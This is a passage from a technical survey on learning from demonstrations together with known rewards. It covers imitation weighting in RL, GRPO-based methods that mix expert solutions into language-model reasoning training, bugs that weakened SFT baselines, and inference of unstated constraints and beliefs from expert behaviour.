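*ANCHOR* (2026) reports that the best amount of imitation varied from task to task. It compares its own KL-based method with cloning terms of different weights, for learners that move from recordings to practice. On a task with a simulated robot hand and a pen, a strong cloning term that never faded made learning more stable than *ANCHOR*'s method did, but led to lower final success. Among terms that faded to zero, a larger starting weight made learning much more stable on the pen and kitchen tasks but gave worse results in a large maze.

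*Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) tested learners that no longer had their original recordings when they began to practise. Varying the weight of the cloning loss from a tenth to ten times its usual value didn't prevent performance from collapsing, but removing the loss did. Learners that started practice with 25,000 steps of fresh experience could learn with the loss, but their final success was still higher without it.

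These learners kept a frozen model of the recorded behaviour, so they didn't lose everything they had learned from it. The model could represent several ways of acting in the same state. With a simpler model based on a bell curve, performance stayed at zero even without the cloning loss.

The Q-filter avoids a schedule by making a yes-or-no decision for each demonstrated action, but this can go wrong when the Q-values are unreliable. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, replace that decision with a gradual weight. They train ten critics and, in one version, multiply the imitation loss for each demonstrated action by

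p = Φ((Q_E − Q_π) / √(σ_E² + σ_π²)),

where Q_E and Q_π are the critics' average estimates for the expert's action and the learner's, σ_E and σ_π measure how much the critics disagree, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The weight is roughly the probability that the expert's action is better. If the estimates are 3 for the detour and 5 for the short road, and both standard deviations are 2, the weight is 0.24. Once the standard deviations fall to 0.5, it is about 0.002, and imitation has practically stopped at that corner.

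Zhu and colleagues also tested bad demonstrations. In a task where a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and move it to a target, they gave the learner one expert attempt mixed with 99 random ones. These demonstrations held back the learner that used the Q-filter, which did worse than the same kind of learner without any demonstrations. The gradual weights remained effective. With better demonstrations, the success rate on this task after a million steps was 61% with the Q-filter and 89% with the better version of the gradual weights, compared with 8% without demonstrations. But Zhu and colleagues found that demonstrations sometimes slowed later learning in tasks that required very dexterous hand movements.

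Other experiments show that a weak expert doesn't have to limit the learner. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, created mediocre experts by stopping several Q-learners before they had finished training. The new learner saw the states these experts reached but not their actions, which it had to infer. Its loss was

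c · L_expert + (1 − c) · L_own,

where L_expert and L_own are the losses on the expert's steps and its own. The weight c depended partly on whether the expert's action had a higher estimated Q-value than the learner's. After 5 million steps, the learner earned 24% to 130% more than ordinary Q-learning in four of five simplified Atari games. In the fifth, Freeway, it learned to ignore the experts and did about as well as ordinary Q-learning, which could already solve the game.

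*Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested two flawed sets of demonstrations on a drawer-opening task. In one set, half of the data came from a random policy, and in the other, the expert's actions contained noise. Behavior cloning failed on the half-random data, but the paper's method, which combines demonstrations with reinforcement learning, reached the same level of reward with both sets.

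Phasing out imitation can be a mistake when the learner has to work with people. DNVI, the Diplomacy program that used human games only as a starting point, moved further from human play during training. In the games among programs, it scored only 2 percentage points more than DORA, which had never seen a human game. It scored about half as much as Diplodocus, which kept its KL penalty for departing from human play throughout training.

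## How are expert solutions and checkable rewards combined in language models?

A language model that solves mathematics problems doesn't have to fit in with human partners, as a Diplomacy program does. Human solutions matter only if they help it find correct answers. In this setting, a worked solution is a demonstration, and a program that checks the final answer supplies the known reward. (An earlier section described methods that infer a reward when there is no checker, and a later one covers rewards for resembling human text.)

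For a problem x with an expert solution y, SFT minimises

−Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the token at position t. RLVR instead maximises the average reward of the answers that the model writes itself. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, point out that SFT is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an odd reward. If y is the expert's solution to problem x, the model earns 1/π(y | x) for writing y word for word, and nothing for any other answer. The less likely the expert's solution is, the larger this reward, so SFT can teach a model things it would never have written. But a correct solution in different words earns nothing.

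### Eight attempts at one problem

Most of the methods in this section build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy gradient method that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often eight, and the checker gives each a reward rᵢ. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones. All tokens in an answer share the same advantage, because the checker doesn't show which step went wrong. GRPO also limits how far a single update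 can change a token's probability.

The group's average reward replaces the separate value estimate that many other methods need. When all eight answers are wrong, however, every reward equals the average of 0, so all advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens when all eight are correct, but then there is little left to learn. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time fails all eight attempts with probability 0.99⁸, or about 92%.

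Problems that a model fails on every attempt are common. In *BREAD*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a small model failed all eight attempts on nearly half of the problems in a batch. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each problem in a widely used mathematics collection, and it failed every attempt on more than half of the problems.

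Qu and colleagues tried several remedies that don't need expert solutions. Rewarding the model for varied token choices made its text increasingly random but didn't help it solve more problems. Rewarding it for getting at least one of several attempts right didn't help either, because training still needs a correct attempt to reinforce.

Mixing in easier problems made the hard ones harder to learn. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which training improves performance on problems that already earn reward and hinders progress on those that don't yet. They demonstrated it with one easy and one hard problem. When the two were unrelated, the model took much longer to learn the hard problem than when it trained on that problem alone.

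### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released two models with 671 billion parameters that differed in their use of demonstrations. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO and automatic checks, without SFT. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It learned to check its own work and try other approaches in long solutions, but the solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

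For DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned the same starting model on thousands of long, readable solutions and then applied GRPO. It used the resulting model to write new solutions and selected good ones. It then fine-tuned the starting model again on about 800,000 examples, some of them unrelated to reasoning, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the same test, and its solutions were much easier to read. Comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of demonstrations on accuracy, because R1 also went through more stages of training.

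Like AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero practised without expert examples. But AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, while R1-Zero started from a model that had learned from an enormous amount of human text and could already solve some of the problems. A weaker model may not get as far by practice alone. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning alone. It improved on an easy set of problems, but on a hard set its reward collapsed to zero.

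SFT followed by reinforcement learning became the standard way to train reasoning models. R1 also served as the expert for training other models, and several of the experiments below use its solutions as demonstrations.

### Adding the expert's solution to the group

Yan and colleagues put the expert's solution directly into the GRPO group. In their method, LUFFY, each group combines seven of the model's own answers with one by R1. They trained on about 45,000 problems, using only R1 solutions that had passed an answer check.

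They also left out the division by the standard deviation. If the model's seven answers are all wrong, the group's mean reward is 1/8, so R1's solution has an advantage of 0.875 and each of the others −0.125, which gives the model something to learn from. If six of its seven answers are correct, the mean rises to 7/8 and the advantage of R1's solution falls to 0.125. The model therefore imitates R1 less on each problem as it learns to solve it, without a preset schedule.

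A complication is that the model tends to learn only the parts of R1's solution that it already finds likely. In the basic version, the push on a token with probability π is proportional to π(1 − π), which is 0.25 for a token with a probability of 50% and 0.01 for one with a probability of 1%. Yet the unlikely tokens may contain the reasoning that the model lacks. Yan and colleagues therefore replace π in the objective with

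f(π) = π / (π + 0.1).

This multiplies the push by the slope of f, which is about 8.3 at a probability of 1% and 0.28 at 50%, so the two tokens get similar pushes of about 0.08 and 0.07. Without this change, the method improved quickly but soon levelled off, and ended up no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

LUFFY averaged 50.1% on six mathematics tests with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics. Reinforcement learning alone averaged 45.5%, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 48.2%. On three tests in other subjects, LUFFY averaged 57.8% and the SFT-then-RL model 44.8%. Yan and colleagues concluded that SFT had caused rigid imitation, but later work disputes how they obtained those SFT scores, as described below.

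### Continuing from part of a solution

The model can also start from part of the expert's solution and finish the rest itself. Salimans and Chen used this idea in Montezuma's Revenge to avoid an exponential search. It is easy to apply to text because any partial solution can serve as a starting state.

In Zhang and colleagues' method, BREAD, the model first tries a problem without help. If all its attempts fail, BREAD splits the expert's solution into ten parts and shows the model the first half. If all attempts still fail, BREAD shows more, and if they all succeed, it shows less. It stops when some attempts succeed and others fail, because GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts. The update uses only the tokens the model wrote.

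Zhang and colleagues also analysed a case in which SFT is useless because the student can't copy the expert's moves. The student has to get from position 0 to position K one place at a time, and at first it moves left or right at random, while the expert jumps two or more places at once. With K = 1,000, an expert that makes 250 jumps of 4, and a limit of 20,000 moves per attempt, the student will almost certainly fail about 268,000 attempts in a row after SFT. A simplified version of BREAD, which starts at the expert's last stop and works backwards, has about a 99% chance of succeeding with ten attempts per stop, or 2,500 in total. The example is extreme, since real SFT usually teaches at least something.

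The experiments used models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On a large mathematics dataset, the 3B model reached 64.7% with BREAD, 53.7% with SFT followed by GRPO, and 47.5% with GRPO alone. On an easier dataset, it reached 84.3% with BREAD and 84.6% with SFT followed by GRPO. BREAD needed the expert's solutions for only 37% of the problems in the first dataset and 19% in the second. On 500 problems that the 3B model had failed to solve in three attempts even after SFT, the model kept improving with BREAD but barely learned with the other methods.

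### POPE and problems the model never solves

Qu and colleagues published POPE, short for privileged on-policy exploration, in January 2026. They selected hard problems, meaning those that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed to solve in 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. The training set contained 256 such problems, with solutions written by people or taken from another reliable source.

POPE prepares each problem once, before training:

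1. Cut the solution at several evenly spaced points, which gives a series of openings of different lengths.
2. Let the model continue from each opening, and keep the shortest one that leads to at least one correct answer.
3. If none does, pick a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
4. Add the opening to the problem, with an instruction to study it and complete the solution.

The model then trains with ordinary GRPO on equal numbers of problems with and without these openings. As in BREAD, it never trains to reproduce the expert's words. But POPE keeps the same opening for a problem throughout training, while BREAD searches for a new one whenever the model fails.

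The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The hard problems are the ones used in training, tested here without any help. HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, and is usually harder than AIME. "16 tries" is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct, and the other columns are for a single attempt.

| Training | Hard problems | Hard problems, 16 tries | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
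|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO on hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| POPE on hard problems | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| SFT on full solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| GRPO, with 1,000 easier problems added | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| POPE, with 1,000 easier problems added | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

Even plain GRPO learned to solve some of the hard problems, because the model occasionally found a correct answer by luck. Adding 1,000 easier problems erased almost all of this progress on single attempts with plain GRPO, but not with POPE. The easier problems improved the AIME score, and POPE added almost nothing to it in that comparison. POPE helped more clearly on HMMT, where it raised the score by 3.4 points with a single attempt and 10.3 points with 16 attempts. Both competitions have only about 30 problems, so small differences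 in score mean little.

Practice with an opening teaches the model to finish a solution from a point it would probably never have reached by itself, so it isn't obvious why this should help on the same problem without the opening. Qu and colleagues attribute the transfer to two abilities. First, the model can follow an instruction to build on text that it could not have written, which gets it to a correct answer. Second, when it reasons at length, it often goes back over earlier steps, so its successful attempts also include ideas close to the start of the problem. Later, without the opening, it only has to reach one of those ideas before it can use what it learned in practice.

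They tested this by changing the instruction to forbid the model from repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning anything in the opening. The model then solved more problems than before when it was given the opening, but fewer when it wasn't. This supports their explanation, although the changed instruction may also have affected the model's reasoning in other ways.

### Hints and examples that disappear

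*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) sometimes places two other solved problems of the same type before a training problem. The probability of adding these examples starts at 0.5 and falls linearly to 0 at the end of training. The reward depends only on the model's answer. The method doesn't need an expert solution for every training problem, and for the reasoning tasks, 20 solved problems per task were enough.

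With GRPO, the examples improved the results in all ten combinations of two 3B models and five reasoning tasks, by 1.3 to 22.3 percentage points. The largest gain was in sorting words alphabetically, where one model's score rose from 53.3% to 75.7%. Showing examples to the same model without training had raised its score only from 1.3% to 8.7%.

Agashe and colleagues also tested Q, a programming language for financial databases that models rarely see in their training data. After training with GRPO alone, the model wrote valid Q code 89.1% of the time but fully solved only 5.0% of the problems. Adding examples lowered the share of valid code to 80.9% but raised the share of problems solved to 26.3%. The examples don't help on every task. With a different policy gradient method, they raised the score on word sorting from 20% to 67% but lowered the score on a matrix task from 8.7% to 1.7%.

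*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, October 2026) combines hints with SFT. Its method, RGPO, uses part of a problem's reference solution as the hint, revealing one more segment each time the model fails on the problem and hiding one each time it succeeds. The model answers every problem without the hint and, if a hint is available, again with it. If an answer written with the hint scores higher than all those written without it, the model trains by SFT on that answer rather than on the reference solution, with the hint removed from the prompt.

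A simulation with deliberately flawed reference solutions shows why both the score check and the gradual hints matter. GRPO solved none of the hard test problems, while RGPO solved 99.5%. A learner that copied the reference solutions solved 12.8%, because it also copied their errors. A learner that always saw the full solution, including the final answer, used that answer and dropped to chance level (1%) without it.

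In an experiment with a 3B language model, RGPO averaged 26.8% on four mathematics tests, compared with 20.6% for BREAD, 19.7% for GRPO and 18.6% for LUFFY. The comparison doesn't include SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and leaving out that baseline turned out to be a serious omission in this field.

### Two bugs in the standard comparison

Many papers had reported that mixing expert solutions into reinforcement learning works better than doing SFT first. Limozin, Durech and colleagues showed in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (April 2026) that two software bugs had made the SFT scores too low in several of these comparisons.

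The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used library for training large models. To save memory, programs split a batch of examples into small pieces and add up their gradients before updating the model. In one configuration, which moves part of the work to the computer's main processor, DeepSpeed used only the gradients from the first piece. With eight pieces, seven eighths of the data would have had no effect on the model. The bug had been present since September 2024 and caused no error message.

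The other bug was in how OpenRLHF, a training program, and some similar software averaged the loss. They averaged it within each small group of solutions, then averaged the group results without accounting for how many tokens each group contained. If one group contains 100 tokens and another 900, each token in the first counts nine times as much as a token in the second.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and together, and measured the average score after SFT on six tests. It was 48.3% with both bugs, 49.1% with only the averaging mistake fixed, 53.4% with only the DeepSpeed bug fixed, and 54.0% with both fixed. Separate software with neither bug gave 53.8%. The mixed methods didn't use DeepSpeed, so its bug had weakened only the SFT models they were compared with. SRFT, one of the mixed methods, had instead been compared with an SFT model trained at a learning rate ten times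 lower than that of the others.

The table compares the corrected results with those of five mixed methods. Scores are average percentages. The mathematics tests for Llama are a subset of those for Qwen.

| Method | Use of expert solutions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other subjects | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Copies them | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
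| SFT, then RL | Copies them first | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| SRFT | SFT and RL losses in every batch | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| HPT | SFT if all attempts fail, otherwise RL | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| Prefix-RFT | Continues from their openings | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| ReLIFT | Alternates RL with SFT on unsolved problems | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| LUFFY | One in each group of eight | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |

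In mathematics, SFT followed by reinforcement learning beat the best mixed method by 3.8 points with Qwen and by 22.2 points with Llama. It also used less computation. A shortened version with 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500 still scored 55.6% with Qwen, using about half as much computation as LUFFY. In other subjects, the corrected recipe scored 59.9%, compared with 44.8% for Yan and colleagues' version, which contradicts their view that SFT damages generalisation. SRFT still scored higher in those subjects, at 62.5%.

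The large gap with Llama is consistent with the zero-gradient problem. After SFT, Llama solved about 60% of the training problems when reinforcement learning began, so most groups probably contained both correct and wrong answers. With LUFFY and ReLIFT, its solve rate started near zero and never exceeded 30%. One expert solution among eight gave Llama far less to imitate than a full round of SFT did.

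The comparison is more direct for some methods than for others. Limozin and colleagues reran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each, and took the other scores from the original papers. With Qwen, their runs of both methods scored lower than the published results, but even LUFFY's published mathematics score of 50.1% is well below 57.0%. For Llama, the published scores also came from training with a simpler prompt. None of these papers tested a mixed method on a model that had already gone through proper SFT, so it might still add something there.

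### Long solutions by models and short solutions by people

These results seem to conflict with POPE, in which Qu and colleagues argue that copying expert solutions through SFT often limits what reinforcement learning can achieve afterwards. When they trained the model on the full solutions for many rounds, it memorised them and then explored too little. When they stopped earlier, its answers resembled neither its original style nor the expert's. They report that reinforcement learning after SFT solved practically no more hard problems than reinforcement learning alone.

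The experiments used very different demonstrations. Limozin and colleagues used about 46,000 solutions written by R1, each up to 8,192 tokens long. These included the checks, false starts and corrections that a model needs when it reasons at length. Qu and colleagues used 256 solutions, mostly of the kind people write for other people, which present a finished argument without showing how the author found it.

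The models being trained also differed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had much to gain from learning R1's way of reasoning. The model in POPE could already reason at length and scored 48% on AIME 2025, so training it to copy short solutions probably replaced long reasoning that worked better.

Both findings can therefore be true. If long solutions that suit the learner are available, copying them first seems best. If only short human solutions are available, they are probably more useful as openings or hints. Qu and colleagues note that suitable long solutions are very expensive to obtain for hard problems, where the learner needs the most help.

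Whether expert solutions suit a model also depends on the model's size. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5B model on 1,000 difficult questions with long solutions by stronger models, and its score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 25.8% to 17.7%. With longer solutions by R1, the score fell to 12.1%.

None of these experiments tests the two explanations against each other, for example by fine-tuning POPE's model on long, correct solutions to the same 256 problems. Limozin and colleagues didn't test POPE or BREAD. Their results also can't show whether copying an expert eventually limits how well a student can perform, because their students were still far below the expert. The best Qwen model scored 40.4% on AIME 2024, about half of R1's score.

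### What practice adds after imitation

In Limozin and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning raised the SFT model's math score by 4.8 points for Qwen and 9.8 points for Llama. Two studies from November 2026 suggest that the gain can be much smaller, or that better SFT can replace it.

Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a 3B model to find faults in the settings and logs of failed AI training jobs. The training set had 1,200 tasks with perfect solutions. A program graded the model's answers and gave partial credit. The table shows average percentage scores on difficult tasks, and on tasks with different wording and fault variants.

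| Training | Difficult tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 34.0 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 37.0 |
| SFT | 82.8 | 85.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 83.0 | 85.8 |

Sagtani and Garg decided in advance to test the gain from GRPO after SFT on two kinds of task. The gain was 0.22 points on the difficult set (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 points on the changed set (0.02 to 0.68). SFT had left about 17 points still to gain on the difficult tasks, so the small gain there was not simply due to a lack of room for improvement.

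They suspect another form of the zero-gradient problem. On 95 of the 160 difficult tasks that the SFT model hadn't mastered, its three test answers to each task received the same score, usually because they missed the same part of the task. If eight answers all score 0.75, their advantages are zero, just as when all eight score 0. SFT had removed most of the random errors, and GRPO can't learn from the consistent ones that remained.

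The test was small, with one model, one training run and 60 steps of GRPO, compared with 500 steps in Limozin and colleagues' main experiments. The perfect demonstrations also favoured SFT. The test shows that practice can add almost nothing when demonstrations already cover a narrow task well, but longer training or a larger model might give a different result.

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the common view that reinforcement learning carries over to new subjects better than SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-7B only on mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on general reasoning tests from 33.8% to 43.8%. SFT with one correct solution per problem did about as well in mathematics but worse on the general tests.

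This comparison gave reinforcement learning more data, since it used eight answers per problem. Hou and colleagues therefore enlarged the SFT dataset. With about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as the model had produced during reinforcement learning, SFT nearly matched reinforcement learning on the general tests. With about 138,000 answers, the total number used in reinforcement learning, it did as well or better, even though around 98,000 of those answers were wrong. Hou and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers still contained useful steps.

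They also found that larger datasets contained more of the rare solution methods, and that models trained on these datasets used those methods more often and more successfully in other subjects. This is consistent with their mathematical analysis of a very simple model, in which reinforcement learning learns every correct method equally well, while SFT learns only those that are common enough in its data.

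SFT did even better than reinforcement learning when the data came from two sources. In the large dataset, the best mixture took 10% of the answers from Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model, and 90% from the copy of Qwen2.5-7B that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The checker's reward had therefore shaped most of the demonstrations. SFT passed on what that copy had learned through practice and added some variety from another model, but this approach still required running reinforcement learning first.

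## What else can demonstrations reveal once the reward is known?

A demonstration that earns less than the best possible return is a poor example to copy, but the shortfall is informative. The expert in the courier example gave up 2 points by going around the market square, perhaps because of a rule, a false belief about the road or bad planning. When the reward is known, the expert's choices are evidence about which explanation is right.

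Bayes' rule gives the general form. For a hypothesis h about anything other than the reward,

P(h | recordings) ∝ P(h) · Π P(a | s, h), with P(a | s, h) = exp(βQ_h(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ_h(s, a′)).

P(h) is the probability of h before seeing the recordings. The product runs over all recorded steps, and the sum over all available actions. Q_h(s, a) is the Q-value that the expert would assign to action a if h were true, computed with the known reward. β again measures how consistently the expert picks the better action. IRL can use the same formula with hypotheses about the reward instead.

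### Rules that nobody stated

Suppose β = 0.2 and the Q-values are 5 for the short road and 3 for the detour. Based on the reward alone, we would expect the expert to take the short road on 60% of trips. The probability that ten recorded trips all avoid it would then be 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. If a rule forbids the short road and the detour is the only alternative, that probability is 1. Ten such trips therefore multiply the odds that the rule exists by about 9,500. Somebody who gave the rule a 1% chance beforehand should now give it about 99%.

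*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) turns this reasoning into an algorithm that chooses among many possible rules. It uses the maximum-entropy model, in which behaviour is as random as possible for a given average return, and the probability of a whole trip is proportional to exp(β × its return). A rule removes some trips and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. If the removed trips had a total probability of m and include none of the N recordings, the recordings become 1/(1 − m)ᴺ times as likely. The best rule is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any recorded trip.

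Without further limits, the best "rule" would forbid everything that the expert didn't do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one small constraint at a time:

1. For each state, action and feature of the environment, compute the share of predicted trips that would include it.
2. Rule out any candidate that appears in a recording.
3. Forbid the remaining candidate with the largest share.
4. Recompute the predictions and repeat, until a new constraint barely improves the match with the recordings.

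After any number of rounds, the chosen constraints remove at least 63% as much probability as the best possible set of the same size.

On a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm inferred only real constraints but missed some. One it missed was a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. That move led away from the goal, so the agent would rarely have made it even if it were allowed, and its absence from the demonstrations was no evidence of a ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very lenient stopping rule, many of the inferred constraints were false.

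Scobee and Sastry also used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, which they divided into one-foot squares. They inferred the reward from an earlier experiment in which people crossed the same space without the obstacle, so the "known" reward was itself an estimate. The algorithm correctly placed an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it missed some blocked squares and marked three free squares as blocked.

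### What can mislead the inference

The figure of 1 in 9,500 assumes that the ten trips are independent. If the same driver made all ten and had never heard of the short road, the recordings contain one mistake repeated ten times. They then have probability 1 whether the explanation is ignorance or the rule, so the calculation can't be used to tell which is correct.

The answer also depends heavily on β. With β = 1, ten detours would have a probability of about 1 in 1.7 billion under the reward alone, so a designer who overestimates the expert's competence will find rules that don't exist. Heavy traffic in the square, or another drawback that the reward leaves out, can also look like a ban.

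Conversely, one careless trip through the square is enough to make the algorithm miss a real rule. That trip has probability zero under a strict ban, so the algorithm rejects the ban however many other trips avoid the square. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this limitation of their method, which needs recordings without any violations.

Later methods relax this requirement with soft constraints, which limit the average cost of violations:

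E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε.

If c is 1 for entering the square and ε is 0.05, then without discounting the driver may enter it about once every 20 trips. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* infers such constraints from near-optimal experts when the reward is given. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that researchers usually assume a known reward because many combinations of rewards and constraints could explain the same demonstrations.

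### Constraint inference with neural networks

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm requires a finite list of states and known dynamics. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) removes both requirements by learning a constraint function from sampled attempts. Many later methods alternate between an inner and an outer step, as *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes. The inner step trains a policy to maximise the known reward under the current constraint. The outer step trains a classifier to distinguish the states this policy visits from those the expert visits, and the classifier becomes the new constraint. If the policy drives through the square and the expert never does, the square is forbidden in the next round.

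The constraint such a method learns is easy to misinterpret. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider a driver who avoids hitting trees, and so also avoids every state from which hitting one is inevitable. Forbidding those states too doesn't change the best safe policy, so safe demonstrations can't show which of the two constraints the driver had in mind. Qadri and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, the standard procedure recovers the larger set of forbidden states.

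A constraint learned from one vehicle's demonstrations can fail to keep another vehicle safe. Suppose a car is heading for a tree at 20 metres per second and can't steer around it. If the car can slow by 5 metres per second each second, it needs 40 metres to stop, so the learned constraint forbids that speed within 40 metres of the tree. A van that can slow by only 4 metres per second each second needs 50 metres. If the van is travelling at the same speed 45 metres from the tree, it satisfies the constraint but still hits the tree.

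Learning a constraint usually also requires some information about bad behaviour, which may be dangerous to collect. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) generates this information with a model of the dynamics, fitted to recordings of safe expert behaviour. The method makes small random changes to the expert's actions and uses the model to predict the results over the next few steps. If the changed actions have a higher predicted return than the expert's, including an estimate of later rewards, the method treats the states along the predicted path as probably forbidden. Training also adjusts the constraint to make the expert's own actions as close to optimal as possible.

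A short proof shows that if the expert's behaviour is the best that the rules allow, any better continuation must break a rule. The proof assumes a perfectly optimal expert, the true dynamics and correct estimates of later rewards, and Zhang, Chou and Chiu don't expect these conditions to hold exactly. If the courier had merely overlooked the short road, for example, the method would wrongly classify that road as forbidden.

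In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and the real forbidden areas averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. An earlier method, ICSDICE, reached 0.43 even though it also had recordings that might contain violations. In five simulated robot tasks, policies trained with the new constraints broke the real ones 35% to 97% less often than policies trained with ICSDICE's constraints, but they earned less reward in three of the five tasks.

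In a simpler test, the estimate was less accurate when the demonstration was further from optimal. Zhang, Chou and Chiu gave the learner one demonstration and specified that the constraint was a boundary at an unknown position. For a simulated running robot, the estimate was −2.98 and the true position was −3. For a four-legged robot, whose demonstration was further from optimal, the estimate was −2.05. The method also works only if the learner can calculate the reward's slope, which rules out many rewards that a learner can only observe.

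### What the expert knows about the environment

Demonstrations reveal the dynamics directly by showing what followed each action. If the expert already knows how the environment works, the expert's choices also carry information about the dynamics. Makino and Takeuchi (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments*, used this information in environments where nobody can see the full state.

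In one task, a tiger is hidden behind one of two doors. The agent can listen, which loses 1 point, or open a door, which earns 10 points if the tiger isn't there and loses 100 if it is. When the agent listens, the sound comes from the correct side 85% of the time. If both doors are equally likely at first, two sounds from the left raise the probability that the tiger is on the left to 97%. If listening were only 60% reliable, the same confidence would require nine more sounds from the left than from the right. An expert who opens a door after hearing two sounds therefore reveals that listening is fairly reliable, even to somebody who never finds out where the tiger was.

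Let θ stand for the unknown parameters, such as the reliability of listening. The probability of a recording has two factors:

P(recording | θ) = Π π_θ(aᵢ | bᵢ) · Π P(zᵢ | θ, earlier actions and observations).

Here zᵢ is what the agent observes after action aᵢ, and bᵢ is its belief before that action, the probability it gives to each possible state. The first factor is the evidence from the expert's choices, with π_θ proportional to exp(βQ) as before. The second is the ordinary evidence from the environment's responses.

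The first factor takes a lot of computation because the learner has to solve the whole planning problem again for every candidate θ. Makino and Takeuchi tried both searching for the single most probable θ and drawing many samples of θ in proportion to their probability. A planner then computes a policy from the result.

A simulated expert generated 100 demonstrations of 100 steps each. With the search method, the typical error in the estimated reliability of listening was 0.048 when the tiger was on the left and 0.061 when it was on the right. The better of two methods that used only the environment's responses had errors of 0.145 and 0.170. The search method's policies did almost as well as the expert, while the policies based only on responses were occasionally very bad. In this experiment, the learner also had to estimate the tiger's penalty, which is part of the reward.

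The second task was a ticket machine that had to understand customers through unreliable speech recognition. The task had 192 hidden states and 15 unknown parameters, covering which routes customers wanted, how they talked and how often recognition failed. Using the expert's choices significantly improved the learned policy, but it didn't reach the expert's level. Makino and Takeuchi suspect the planner had too little time to evaluate each candidate accurately.

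### What the expert wrongly believes

Makino and Takeuchi assume that the expert's knowledge is correct. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, drop this assumption and look for the dynamics that the person seems to believe in. Their model of the person is

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a),

where T is the person's mental model of the dynamics. The person picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q). The algorithm knows R and searches for the T that makes the recorded actions most likely. A courier who believes that the road through the square is a dead end, for example, takes the best route under that T.

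One task is rarely enough to identify T. If a person always tries to reach the same target, the recordings fit a mental model in which every action leads straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different known goals. They sometimes also assume that some available action could really produce whatever outcome the person expects. Their algorithm can in principle work without known rewards, but they found that the correct beliefs were then usually too difficult to learn.

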